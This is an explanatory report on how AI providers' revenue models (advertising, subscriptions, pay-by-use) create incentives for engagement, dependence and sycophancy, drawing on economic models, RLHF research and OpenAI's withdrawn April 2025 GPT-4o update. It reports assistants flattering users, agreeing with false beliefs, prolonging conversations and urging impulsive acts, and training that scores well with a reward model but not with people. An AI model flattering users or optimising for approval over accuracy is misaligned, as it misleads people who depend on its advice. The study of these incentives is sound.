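# Why AI companies have incentives to shape what users believe and to make them dependent

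## How AI companies earn money from users

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A provider is a company that trains or operates an AI assistant and offers it to users.

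AI companies earn more when users return often, stay loyal and trust the answers. Accurate answers are one way to achieve this, but there are others. An assistant that agrees with people may please them more than one that corrects them, and an assistant that holds years of someone's personal history is inconvenient to leave, whatever its quality. Companies sometimes decline to act on these incentives because the likely damage to their reputation is too great or because their leaders think it would be wrong.

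### Who pays, and for what

Most people who use an assistant pay nothing for it. They get a limited version, and the provider pays for the expensive chip time each answer takes. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for more use and better features. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), now includes "dots", agents that run around the clock, watch a user's email and calendar, and act without a prompt. Businesses buy accounts for their staff. Developers who build a model into their own software usually pay by use, as do many large companies. The provider measures their use in tokens, the short fragments into which a model breaks text, code or images. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and expects it to remain the source of most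 of its revenue.

OpenAI has by far the larger user base. On December 2, 2026, it reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying users, including both consumers and businesses. Weekly users had numbered 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to the tally of company announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, which means roughly 7% of weekly users paid. By November the share was 8.5%, a figure OpenAI gave investors, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). About 1.1 billion weekly users still bring in no subscription revenue.

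Anthropic, by contrast, earns most of its revenue from large customers. The investor-research site Sacra attributes $26.1 billion, or 74%, of the company's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 to about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000, and the other 26% to about 40 million smaller customers. That averages about $2.2 million a year for each large customer and $230 for each small one.

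For the third quarter of 2026 (July to September), the two companies' results compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |

OpenAI's figures come from investor documents reported in Jin's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, and Anthropic's come from its filing with the US securities regulator. The operating loss is the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeds revenue. The adjusted margin is profit or loss as a share of revenue, after each company leaves out certain costs.

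The two columns are not exactly comparable. OpenAI's loss excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд*, which relays the Journal's figures, so the gap in losses is wider than it looks. The gap in revenue is probably narrower. The Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

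OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on November 4 that businesses now supply most of its revenue, according to CNA's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales from enterprises*. This makes OpenAI more like Anthropic, which also earns most of its money from organisations. But the great majority of OpenAI's users are individuals who pay little or nothing, so pressure from paying businesses to be accurate may do little for someone who asks a free chatbot about a rash or a quarrel. How much it helps them depends on how much of the product the two groups share.

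### Why growth is urgent

OpenAI spent a little over two dollars for every dollar it took in last quarter. Anthropic came close to breaking even, but its future obligations are much larger than its revenue. Its purchase and lease commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's revenue over the past twelve months was about $35 billion, based on Sacra's split.

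Providers have to book chips and data centres years ahead. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) pointed out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that a provider whose contract has no exit clause pays whether or not it uses the capacity, and that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending or cancel at any time. Much of the income could therefore disappear within months, while some of the bills run for a decade.

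An extra customer is unusually valuable to an AI provider because reserved chips cost much the same whether they are idle or busy. Until the chips are full, most of what a new customer pays goes towards a bill the provider owes anyway. Providers could also raise prices to cover the bill, but competition makes that difficult, and OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. The other options are to attract more users, get each user to use the product more, or get a larger share of users to pay. If another 1% of weekly ChatGPT users took the Plus plan at its American price, OpenAI would gain 12 million subscribers and about $2.9 billion a year.

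Investors add to the pressure on AI companies to grow. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 and has had trouble raising money privately. It had collected less than half of a planned $30 billion by early November and now seeks $20 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. At the third quarter's rate of loss, $20 billion would last less than six months, not counting the cash OpenAI already holds. A company in that position has no profits to show investors, so it has to persuade them with growth.

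Some things ease this pressure, at least at Anthropic. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is also a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Amodei was speaking of how fast to train and release powerful systems. It is less clear what the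 promise means for small daily decisions, such as how readily an assistant agrees with its user.

### What providers count

A provider can get an early sign of whether it will grow, long before the annual accounts, by watching what users do. *Engagement* is how much people use a product, which companies measure in messages, time spent or days active. A student who opens an assistant on 25 days of the month and sends it forty messages a day is highly engaged, whether or not her marks improve. *Retention* is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month, or who renew a subscription. If a hundred people try an assistant on a Monday and forty open it again the following Monday, its one-week retention is 40%.

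Companies that sell to businesses also report net revenue retention, which measures changes in customers' spending rather than how many customers stay. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives the example of customers who together spent $100 a year earlier and now spend roughly $900, even after subtracting those who cut back or left. The figure can be high even if many customers leave, as long as a few others spend far more. Business customers also shift their spending between AI companies. An OpenRouter analysis cited by The Wall Street Journal found that, among some 120,000 companies that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, Anthropic's share of the spending fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half by September.

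AI providers don't want users to leave for rivals, and one protection against this is *lock-in*, where switching costs keep users with a provider even when a rival is better. A switching cost is whatever a user loses by moving, in money, time, data, habit or attachment. For example, a man whose assistant has two years of notes on his diet, his medicines and his children's schools might try a friend's assistant and find it better, but stay with his own because he can't face explaining everything again. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the consultancy Forrester already advises businesses to "resist long-term contracts" with Anthropic for fear of lock-in.

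*Dependence* is a user's practical or emotional reliance on an assistant that makes it hard or painful to do without. An office worker who used to write her own letters, and now cannot start one when the service is down, is dependent in this sense. Lock-in is a condition of the market, so she can be dependent without any lock-in if a rival's assistant would serve her just as well.

An *attention economy* is a market in which companies compete for people's time and sell access to it, usually to advertisers. On commercial television, for example, viewers watch for free while advertisers pay for time between programmes. ChatGPT has carried advertising since February 2026, so AI assistants are now partly in this market too.

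### Answers that nobody can check

In most markets, companies keep customers by serving them well, because customers notice bad quality and leave. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying for it, and a diner can judge a meal after eating it. With other purchases, the buyer cannot judge the quality even afterwards. Economists call these credence goods, after the "credence qualities" that Michael Darby and Edi Karni named in 1973. Darby and Karni gave the example of an appendix operation, after which the patient recovers and feels the same whether or not the organ needed to come out.

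An AI company sells all of these types of goods through the same text box in its assistant. A programmer who asks for code can run it and see within seconds if it fails. This check can miss problems such as security holes, but it catches many errors and takes almost no effort.

Now suppose someone asks the same assistant whether to leave her husband. The assistant has only her side, and it tells her that her feelings are valid and that she deserves better. She leaves, and a year later she is lonelier in some ways and happier in others. She still cannot tell whether the advice was good, because she cannot know how the year would have gone if she had stayed. The advice may also have changed how she remembers the marriage, and so the standard by which she judges the advice.

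If users cannot tell a sound answer from a poor one, a provider that spends money on sounder answers gains few customers by it. Users instead judge a reply by what they can observe at once, which is whether it was fluent, confident and kind, and whether it took their side. This leaves room for *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts support. For example, a man shows an assistant his plan for a restaurant with no parking and no lunch trade, and it calls the plan exciting and well thought out. Until the restaurant opens, he will probably like that answer better than the truth.

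This argument has limits. Patients cannot check their surgeons' work either, but licences, lawsuits and second opinions help protect them. AI users can get a second opinion from a rival assistant in about a minute. They may also judge an assistant by the answers they can check, and so trust its advice about marriage less if it gets train times wrong. This last protection is weaker than it looks, because being accurate about facts and being candid about feelings are different abilities, and an assistant could easily have only one of them.

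### Three motives

A provider could have several reasons to influence its users, and each calls for different evidence. The simplest is to keep them using the product. This motive gives the provider no reason to prefer that users hold particular beliefs, so its assistant would, if anything, agree with each user, telling a vegetarian that meat is cruel and a cattle farmer that it is wholesome.

Another motive is to sell advertisers access to users. Advertisers care about what users buy, so any slant in the AI's answers would favour particular products and would change when the advertisers changed.

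The provider may also want its users to hold particular views, such as on its rivals, the safety of AI or a law that would restrict it. One would then expect its answers to lean the same way for all users, whatever their own views. People who run these companies do have such interests. Brockman and his wife planned a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that works to elect candidates friendly to AI, but later cancelled it. The planned donation is evidence that they have a stake in public opinion, but not of what ChatGPT tells its users.

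None of these motives requires bad intent. Suppose a product team tests two versions of an assistant on a million users each. The first points out mistakes in people's household budgets a little more often, and the second keeps slightly more users. The team releases the second, reasonably believing that people return to what helps them. Nobody has decided to flatter anyone, and perhaps nobody has read enough of the conversations to notice that the released version points out fewer mistakes. Similarly, an employee who sincerely thinks AI will do great good may write training guidelines that describe its benefits warmly and its risks briefly, and consider the result balanced.

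## How advertising and subscriptions reward different things

Suppose a user, Maria, sends an assistant 600 messages a month, and each message costs the provider one cent. If Maria pays a $20 subscription, the provider makes $14 a month from her. If she pays nothing and advertisers pay 1.5 cents per message, the provider makes $3. If the assistant then becomes more absorbing and she sends 1,200 messages, profit from the subscription falls to $8, while profit from ads doubles to $6. The table adds a provider that charges her two cents per message.

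| Monthly profit from Maria (invented figures) | 600 messages | 1,200 messages |
|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | $14 | $8 |
| Ads at 1.5 cents a message | $3 | $6 |
| Pay-by-use at 2 cents a message | $6 | $12 |

A provider that earns its money from subscriptions wants users to renew, and their extra messages only cost it money. A provider that earns its money from ads wants them to send more messages. Pay-by-use pricing also rewards volume, but users see the bill. If the assistant needs three attempts at something it could have done in one, they pay for all three and have a reason to complain or switch. When advertisers pay, users lose only time on wasted messages.

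When a provider has idle chips, Maria's extra messages cost it almost nothing. The subscription brings in $20 whether she sends 600 messages or 1,200, while the ads bring in $9 for 600 messages and $18 for 1,200. So the subscription provider may not mind heavy use, but only the ad-funded provider gains from it directly.

Subscriptions can still reward dependence. Maria decides about once a month whether to keep paying. If she stays for a year at 600 messages a month, the provider makes $168, and if she cancels after three months it makes $42. Her decision depends on how much she would mind losing the assistant on the day the payment is due. She might mind because it is good, but also because she no longer writes her own letters or has grown attached to it. Because the fee is fixed, the most profitable subscriber is one who dreads being without the assistant but hardly uses it. The provider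 also has a reason to save on each answer, for example by sending Maria's questions to a cheaper model, and she may not notice that the answers have got worse.

### How ads came to ChatGPT

Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at Harvard in May 2024 that he found ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling", and that he had called advertising a last resort. Less than a year later, leaked forecasts showed that OpenAI expected $1 billion from its free users in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029. In May 2025 the company hired Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed. Altman paused the advertising work that December during an internal "code red", but only for a few weeks.

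Simo announced the ads on January 16 in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which also set out the company's advertising principles. The test began on February 9 with logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans had no ads. According to PPC Land, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000.

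By June that price had fallen from $60 to $25, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*. At the lower price, OpenAI has to show 2.4 times as many ads to earn the same revenue.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's ad system to small businesses in May and expanded it to 31 European countries in August. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, but its September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries is 89.

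OpenAI reports its ad revenue as an annualized run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. The rate passed $100 million within six weeks of the launch and reached $1 billion on August 31. In early December the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had been $2 billion before the holidays and had since reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure is based on a single day, Cyber Monday (November 30), when retailers advertise more heavily than on almost any other day. Friar said it would take time for that rate to become normal, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*.

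OpenAI's targets are much higher. In April it told investors to expect $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. Even if ads had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from their launch until August, and at the Cyber Monday rate since then, the year's total would be little more than $1.5 billion.

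In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The invented price of 1.5 cents a message is therefore too simple. An hour-long conversation about a bad day at work may earn OpenAI nothing, while three messages about mattresses may lead to a click it is paid for. So OpenAI gains more from conversations that come close to a purchase than from long conversations as such. It still gains when people bring more of their lives to ChatGPT, because it cannot know in advance which conversations will turn to something an advertiser sells.

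### What OpenAI has promised

In its January principles, OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and always appear separately, with a label. Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data. OpenAI also promised to always offer a way to avoid ads and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Free users can now turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

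OpenAI has built its system to keep the promise about answers. One set of models writes the reply, and another, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, reads the conversation, searches for suitable ads and enters them in an auction. The winning ad appears below the reply. If the ad arrives late, the reply goes out without it. The ads system also writes a short introduction relating the ad to the conversation, so users do read some AI-written text meant to interest them in a product. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* cautions that this is OpenAI's own description, and that nobody outside the company has confirmed the separation.

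If the system works as described, a sauce company cannot pay to have its product included in a recipe from ChatGPT. But the staff who decide how ChatGPT answers work for the company that sells the ads. Suppose they test a version of ChatGPT that often ends its replies by offering to compare products, and clicks on ads rise by 2%. The company then has a reason to release that version, even though no advertiser has influenced any answer and the ad and answer systems have exchanged nothing.

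In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, OpenAI's head of product for ads said the company does not use ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. A company can keep to that and still aim for more messages, more days of use, or more weekly users. OpenAI aimed for more weekly users until this month. In an early December memo, Greg Brockman made revenue the most important measure instead, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He told staff that if the same spending could win more users in one region or more future revenue in another, they should prefer the revenue. This might reduce the pressure to make the free product absorbing for its own sake, but a free user brings in revenue only by seeing ads or by starting to pay.

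OpenAI has already loosened some of its original limits on ads. In February it said that ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. Its engineers still allow no ads when someone is discussing their own mental health, but they now think an ad might be acceptable when someone is learning about mental illness in general. OpenAI also promised in February, in *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026), to prevent narrow targeting. Advertisers can now upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular customers, and users who click an ad can chat with a brand-sponsored agent, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. These changes do not break a principle outright, and OpenAI had said it would expand as its safeguards improved, but they show how much room the principles leave.

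Ads and answers will be harder to keep apart in dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. A dot can choose a product and buy it, so there may be no list of options for an ad to appear beside. OpenAI says it does not use information from dots to target ads, but it has not ruled out advertising in them, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*.

One OpenAI researcher resigned after the company announced the ads. She wrote in The New York Times that people tell chatbots about their medical fears and religious doubts, and that advertising based on what they share could manipulate them "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent" (quoted in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*).

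### Other providers' choices

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why the company decided to keep Claude free of ads. Its main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and the bedroom, while one with ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. The user could not easily tell which consideration had shaped the advice.

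Anthropic also objects to ads that sit apart from the answers, as OpenAI's do, because they still reward a company for how much time people spend and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It argues that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it. Ten months of ChatGPT ads fit that prediction fairly well, though that is a short record and a single case.

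Refusing ads costs Anthropic much less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from large customers and has far fewer free users to pay for than ChatGPT's billion. Refusing ads can also attract users. Early in 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which a therapist interrupts advice to promote a dating site. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and its daily users rose 11% after the game, according to figures in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. Any Super Bowl commercial might have produced some of that growth.

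Anthropic overstates its case when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", because subscriptions reward renewal, whatever the customer's reason for renewing, and pay-by-use pricing rewards heavier use. Anthropic also leaves itself room to change its mind, and promises only to explain its reasons if it does.

Three larger companies had big advertising businesses before they had chatbots. Meta uses what people say to its AI features to choose the ads they see across its apps, so a conversation can make Meta money even if no ad appears in it. Microsoft places ads in its Copilot assistant and reports that using whole conversations helps it pick more relevant ones. Google chooses ads for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, based on both the user's query and the text of the summary. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes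 these practices, but it is mainly about what happens to users when one company sells both ads and subscriptions.

### Selling ads and subscriptions together

Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of a platform with no competitors. Its users differ in one way, which is how much they value good answers. The model gives each user a number for this, θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The platform cannot see anyone's θ, so it offers a menu of plans and lets people choose. Each plan has a quality of service *q*, an ad load α (from 0 for no ads to 1 for the maximum) and a price *T*. A user's benefit from a plan is

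θ × *q* × (1 − δα) − *T*

where δ is the share of the service's usefulness that a full ad load destroys. Ads might do this by steering recommendations, by making users doubt them, or by making people hold back personal details that the assistant needs.

Quality costs the platform *q*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Ads bring in an amount that doesn't depend on quality, plus λ*q*α, which grows with quality. The λ reflects the assumption that advertisers gain more from a better assistant because it better understands what people want to buy.

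Suppose the platform earns money only from subscriptions. If it offered a decent cheap plan to people with a low θ, some premium subscribers would switch to it unless the platform cut the premium price. That price cut would lose the platform more than the cheap plan brought in. The most profitable menu of plans therefore gives no useful service to the half of users with the lowest θ.

Ads make it profitable to serve people who would pay little. In one of the paper's illustrations, δ is 0.6, so a full ad load removes 60% of the service's usefulness. Under the paper's formulas, the lowest quarter of users in this case still get nothing useful. The next 42% see full ads and are better off than they would be with subscriptions alone. The 18% above them see some ads and the top 15% see none, but both groups are worse off than with subscriptions alone.

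People who see no ads still lose from them. Their service is unchanged, but the plans just below theirs are now worse, so switching down is less attractive and the platform can charge them more. In this illustration, their price rises by roughly 5% to 8%.

The paper then examines what happens if a regulator limits the ad load, measuring the result by consumer surplus, the total benefit to users after subtracting what they pay. In an example where δ is 0.9, consumer surplus is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the full load. The moderate cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, so the platform has to offer premium users a better deal to keep them from switching. It also preserves some of the advertising revenue that makes it worthwhile to serve people with a low θ. As the cap tightens further, the platform stops serving most of those people, and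 consumer surplus falls below its level under a ban.

This result is possible but depends on ads doing a great deal of harm. When δ is 0.9, a full ad load destroys nine-tenths of the service's usefulness, which seems far more than a labelled ad below a reply would destroy. In the earlier illustration, where δ is 0.6, a slight cap on ads would lower consumer surplus because some people would lose the service the ads had paid for.

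The model also assumes a single monopolist. In a market with competitors, a subscriber could move to Claude if ChatGPT raised the price of its ad-free plan, and this would limit how far the price could rise. Users in the model know how good each plan is, but real users often don't when they ask for advice they cannot check. The model also leaves out habit and attachment, so it cannot show whether ads would lead a company to make its product harder to stop using.

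*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) models companies such as Netflix and The New York Times, which sell access to content and also show ads. It finds that when ads become more profitable, a platform can have less reason to invest in good content. The platform wants to show more content to people who pay little, because they now bring in more ad revenue, but the better that content is, the more it tempts premium subscribers to switch to a cheaper plan.

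The two papers differ largely over whether better quality makes ads more valuable. Ji and colleagues assume that it does, but admit that Google's and Microsoft's practices do not prove it. For an assistant, the answer probably depends on the topic. A careful comparison of running shoes may well make a user readier to click on a shoe ad. But a user who gets careful advice about a quarrel with her sister is unlikely to buy anything, so advertising gives the provider little reason to make that advice good.

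### Whether people notice ads, and whether they mind

Ji and colleagues cite two studies of advertising in chatbots. Tang and colleagues found in 2025 that people can fail to recognise a sponsored recommendation in a chatbot's reply, even when the chatbot discloses it. In an experiment published in 2026, Qin, Lin and Zhang found that when people had explicitly asked for a product and the chatbot disclosed that it was advertising, they trusted the AI less because it seemed less neutral.

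Together, these findings mean that a provider may lose trust when people notice its ad labels, and the labels do not protect people who overlook them. An honest provider may therefore lose trust that a less honest one keeps. The first finding concerns ads woven into the reply, though, and people may find it easier to spot an ad in its own box below the answer, as in ChatGPT.

People may also tell an assistant less if it carries ads. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% said advertising would make them less willing to let the assistant personalise its answers. Surveys like this often overstate what people later do.

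OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it has not published those measures. Steady trust would be good news only if the answers deserved it, and trust would likely also stay steady if people had not noticed any influence.

### Whether ads pay for free access

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that most people cannot or will not pay. Friar said in Davos in January that the company's mission is to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). This is a serious argument, because a student in Lagos or Dhaka may get more from a free assistant with ads than from a better one she can't afford, and in the model above a company selling only subscriptions might not serve her at all. Advertising has paid for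 television and web search for decades.

Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* argues that a television commercial takes a few minutes of the viewer's time, while ChatGPT matches ads to what people have confided in it. It adds that other companies have broken pledges similar to OpenAI's. Facebook settled with American regulators over its privacy promises in 2011, and a quiz app later harvested data on up to 87 million people. This doesn't mean OpenAI will break its pledges, and its principles are at least specific enough for outsiders to notice some breaches.

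It is also unclear how much free access the ads pay for now. ChatGPT gained most of its users before it showed any advertising, and investors covered much of the cost. At the $2 billion rate, ads bring in about $500 million a quarter, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI lost in the third quarter. That is about 15 cents a month for each of the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week without paying, so one subscriber paying $20 a month brings in as much as about 130 free users. For now, a free user is probably worth more to OpenAI as a possible subscriber than as an audience for ads.

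The defence therefore depends on advertising growing much larger. To earn $100 billion a year from the same 1.1 billion people, OpenAI would need about $90 from each, compared with less than $2 today. Some of the increase could come from more users or more relevant ads. The rest would have to come from showing more ads or getting people to act on them more often.

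## How training on user approval produces flattery

A company's targets for users or revenue affect an assistant's answers only through the staff who train the model and decide which version to release. Those staff need a way to tell which version is better, and much of what they can measure is whether people like the answers.

### From a business goal to an answer

A provider begins with a language model that can continue any text, and trains it on examples of good answers. It then usually applies *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They cannot judge the millions of answers the model writes during training, so engineers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores any answer. In the most common design, the gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose the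 higher-scoring answer. A gap of zero predicts an even split, a gap of 0.4 predicts about 60%, and a gap of 1 predicts 73%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The provider then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random group of users, leaving another group with the old one, and comparing what the two groups do. The test can itself select for approval, as in the earlier example of the household budgets, even if the training ignored what users like.

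Meta has described a process like this with engagement as the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) explains how the company trained the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained reward models mainly on the choices of trained annotators, updated the chat model, and ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version to measure how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures, regularity by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%.

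The exception was version 12. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high share, yet usage fell by 2.9%. Training had produced answers that scored better with the reward model than with people. The team now treats a share above 65% as a warning.

These characters are for entertainment, and the A/B tests did not measure flattery. The work shows that a company can increase engagement by training for it, but not how that training affects honesty.

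### When flattery scores higher

Take the man from earlier who wants to open a restaurant with no parking and no lunch trade. A blunt answer, which tells him the plan will probably fail, scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. A flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the training puts a weight *w* on approval and 1 − *w* on accuracy, the totals are:

blunt: 0.9 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

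flattering: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

They are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that, flattery wins.

| Weight on approval (invented scores) | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.735 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

If an engineer raised the weight from 0.40 to 0.45, perhaps for good reasons, this small change would make the training favour the other answer.

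Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mathematically. In the simplest case, training multiplies the odds that a model agrees with a user's false belief by

*e*^(β × gap)

where the gap is how much higher agreement scores than correction, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with false beliefs 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, a gap of about 0.4. With β at 1, the model ends up agreeing 27% of the time. With β at 5, it agrees 65% of the time, more often than the raters themselves favoured agreement. A model that almost never agreed with false beliefs to begin with would change much less.

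This effect depends on raters favouring agreement, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The correcting replies scored higher for the rest, and selecting high-scoring replies to those questions made the model less sycophantic.

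Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of people's choices between AI answers. They found only a weak preference for validating answers, and it was often strongest where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers, voters chose the more agreeable answer 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. In the other pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable.

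When the user made an unsound moral or personal claim, however, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena. It trailed by 2 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values, which came from annotators in five countries. Chatbot Arena's voters are users who pick the answers they like, much as people press thumbs-up in an app. The two collections differ in other ways too, but a provider that trains on its own users' reactions may be using one of the more flattery-prone sources of feedback.

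### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained on its own users' reactions and had to withdraw the resulting update in April 2025. The company published two explanations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said the decision was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure of success. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, defended the measure, saying that people return to a product they find useful.

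That spring OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This corresponds to an increase in *w* in the example above.

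Engineers made many versions and tested a handful on users. One, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI confirms that the A/B tests looked good but does not mention return rates. The company later promised not to optimise for time spent, but that promise would still have allowed it to choose HH for its return rate.

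Before the release, the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off, according to a member of that team. It did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to good user data than to its own experts' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

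OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

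The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and also flattered users. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. So the rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in the default model for hundreds of millions of people.

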